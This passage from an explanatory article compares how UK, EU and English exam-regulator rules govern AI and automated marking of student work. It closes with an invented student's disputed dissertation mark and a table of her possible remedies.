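People can also rely on the GDPR's separate duties of fairness and accuracy, as in Norway's challenge to the International Baccalaureate's grades.

### Britain's looser version

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. An organisation no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent to let a machine make most significant decisions. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about a person's health or ethnicity.

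In return, the organisation must tell people about significant decisions it makes this way and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. These safeguards resemble the EU's, but they usually apply after the decision has been made. A British student can have an automated mark reviewed, but may have no right to stop the university from using automated marking.

The Act defines an automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". This is clearer than the old wording, because it suggests that a reviewer who approves everything doesn't count as meaningful involvement. The Act doesn't specify how much attention is enough, though ministers can make regulations about which cases meet the test. British courts don't have to follow the CJEU's rulings on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet, since both came after the UK had left the EU's legal system.

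### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them. It classes several kinds of assessment system as high-risk, including those that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Developers of high-risk systems will have to test them for accuracy, manage the quality of the training data, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and overrule it. Organisations that use these systems to make decisions about people will have to tell those people.

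These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, however, schools and employers have been banned from using AI to infer the emotions of students or staff, except for medical or safety reasons.

The Act also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly harms their interests. Unlike Article 22, this right applies even if the decision wasn't fully automated, so a university couldn't avoid it by having a lecturer approve the mark. Lawyers may disagree about whether anyone can use this right before the rest of the high-risk rules apply.

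The Act's high-risk rules have exceptions for systems that do a narrow preparatory task or look for unusual patterns in decisions people have already made. Software that only checks human markers for inconsistency might qualify. But the exceptions don't cover systems that profile people, and the EU's definition of profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's performance at work. It is debatable whether that definition also covers marking a student's essay.

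### Why an examiner in England must be a person

Ofqual has a simpler rule for school and vocational qualifications in England. It defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", according to *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* (2023), a notice from Gateway Qualifications, which awards vocational qualifications. Software therefore can't be the only marker, or the only reviewer when a student asks for a second look. Gateway says the rule also covers work that a school or college marks itself.

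In September 2023, Ofqual told all awarding organisations that AI could not be the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024), its policy paper on AI, gives two reasons. Ofqual's regulations require human judgement in marking, and it considers the risk of bias, inaccuracy and unexplained marks too great for exams that affect people's opportunities. Even if AI became an excellent marker, the first reason would apply until Ofqual changed its rules. The second depends on evidence, which Ofqual says it is collecting.

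The paper defines AI narrowly, as technology that is adaptive and autonomous. This excludes computer marking that follows a fixed scheme set by experts, and Ofqual warns against confusing statistical modelling with AI. By that definition, the formula that calculated England's grades in 2020 was probably not AI, because it was fixed arithmetic. A rule about AI would therefore not necessarily stop anyone from calculating grades the same way again.

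Ofqual updated the paper on 16 July 2026. The new version puts more emphasis on innovation and growth, but Ofqual said in its announcement that "our regulatory approach remains the same". BATOD, a charity for teachers of deaf children, reproduced the announcement in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment*, by the exam software company RM, observes that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow.

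The industry would like the rules to change. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues that regulation should develop alongside the evidence, and describes a project in which AI marked tens of thousands of responses and matched the benchmark marks on more than 91% of them. It doesn't specify the kind of responses, which matters because 91% agreement would be remarkable for essays but unimpressive for one-word answers.

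Ofqual's rule requires a person to take part in marking, but not to think hard about the mark. An exam board whose examiners only glanced at each machine mark before approving it could claim that the AI wasn't the sole marker. But Ofqual wrote in Tes that students can legitimately expect trained examiners to mark their work with expert judgement. In law, a "legitimate expectation" can sometimes bind a public body, although Freddie Sherry's claim to one failed in Ireland.

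### Academic judgement at university

Ofqual's rule doesn't cover university degrees. A student in England or Wales who has exhausted a university's own appeals can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), but not about whether an essay deserved a higher mark. The Higher Education Act 2004 bars the OIA from considering a complaint to the extent that it concerns "academic judgment". Courts have also long refused to second-guess marks.

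Judges and adjudicators have a sensible reason not to re-mark students' work. They cannot say whether a dissertation on medieval trade deserves 58 or 62, and if they tried, every disappointed student would have a reason to complain. Students can still challenge the facts and the procedure, for example if the university lost a page or ignored its own rules.

Jim Dickinson argues in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that AI marking might weaken the universities' protection. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential. The protection therefore assumes that an expert looked at the work and formed an opinion. A student can't dispute the opinion, but can dispute whether anyone formed one. Dickinson thinks that "who, or what, decided this mark?" is a question of fact that the OIA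 can investigate.

In a case the OIA summarised in July 2025, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA found it reasonable to trust the marker's account over an AI detector's result. A marker's account would help a university less if the marker had to admit that software generated the proposed mark. The usual safeguard is to have a lecturer sign off each mark, but a lecturer anchored by the software's mark may not have formed an independent opinion.

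The argument is persuasive but untested. A university could reply that its academics used their judgement when they wrote the rubric, tested the model and decided to trust it. That seems weaker than judging the essay itself, since nobody would accept that a professor had marked an essay by choosing a good teaching assistant. A better reply would be that the lecturer read the essay and agreed with the mark. That claim would be hard to disprove unless the marking software had recorded how long the lecturer spent on the essay.

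### One disputed mark

Priya is an invented student in her final year. A language model gives her dissertation 58, and a lecturer who can see the mark opens the file for forty seconds and approves it. With a 60 she would have got a 2:1, which the job she wants requires. Her rights depend on where she studies and on what kind of qualification it is:

| Rule | What Priya could demand | Main obstacle |
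|---|---|---|
| Due process, as in Houston | Enough information to check the mark | She must be at a public institution and show that she has a protected interest comparable to a teacher's contract |
| New York's test, as in *Lederman* | Cancellation of an irrational mark | The burden of proof is high, and a 58 is rarely irrational |
| GDPR, Article 22 | An explanation, a chance to respond and a decision by a person | The university will say that the lecturer decided |
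| UK rules since February 2026 | Information, a chance to respond and human intervention | She must show that the lecturer's involvement wasn't meaningful |
| EU AI Act | Notice that the university used AI, and an explanation of its role | The main duties start in December 2027 |
| Ofqual's rule | A human marker | It would apply to an A level essay but not to her dissertation |
| Complaint to the OIA | An inquiry into whether the lecturer formed a view | The OIA can't decide what the dissertation deserves |

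At an English university, Priya's best evidence would be that the lecturer spent only forty seconds on her dissertation. Nobody can read a dissertation in that time, so she could argue that the human involvement wasn't meaningful and that no academic exercised any judgement. It would also help her if the lecturer had approved 200 marks in a row without changing any. She would first have to find out that the university keeps records of this, and she might not know to ask unless it had told her that it used AI.

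Her case would be much weaker if the lecturer had spent an hour on the dissertation and still approved the 58, even if the machine's mark had influenced the decision. A court can establish whether somebody read her work, but it has no good way to measure how much the mark swayed the lecturer in a single case.

If Priya wins, a person who hasn't seen the first mark will probably mark her work again, and may also give her 58.
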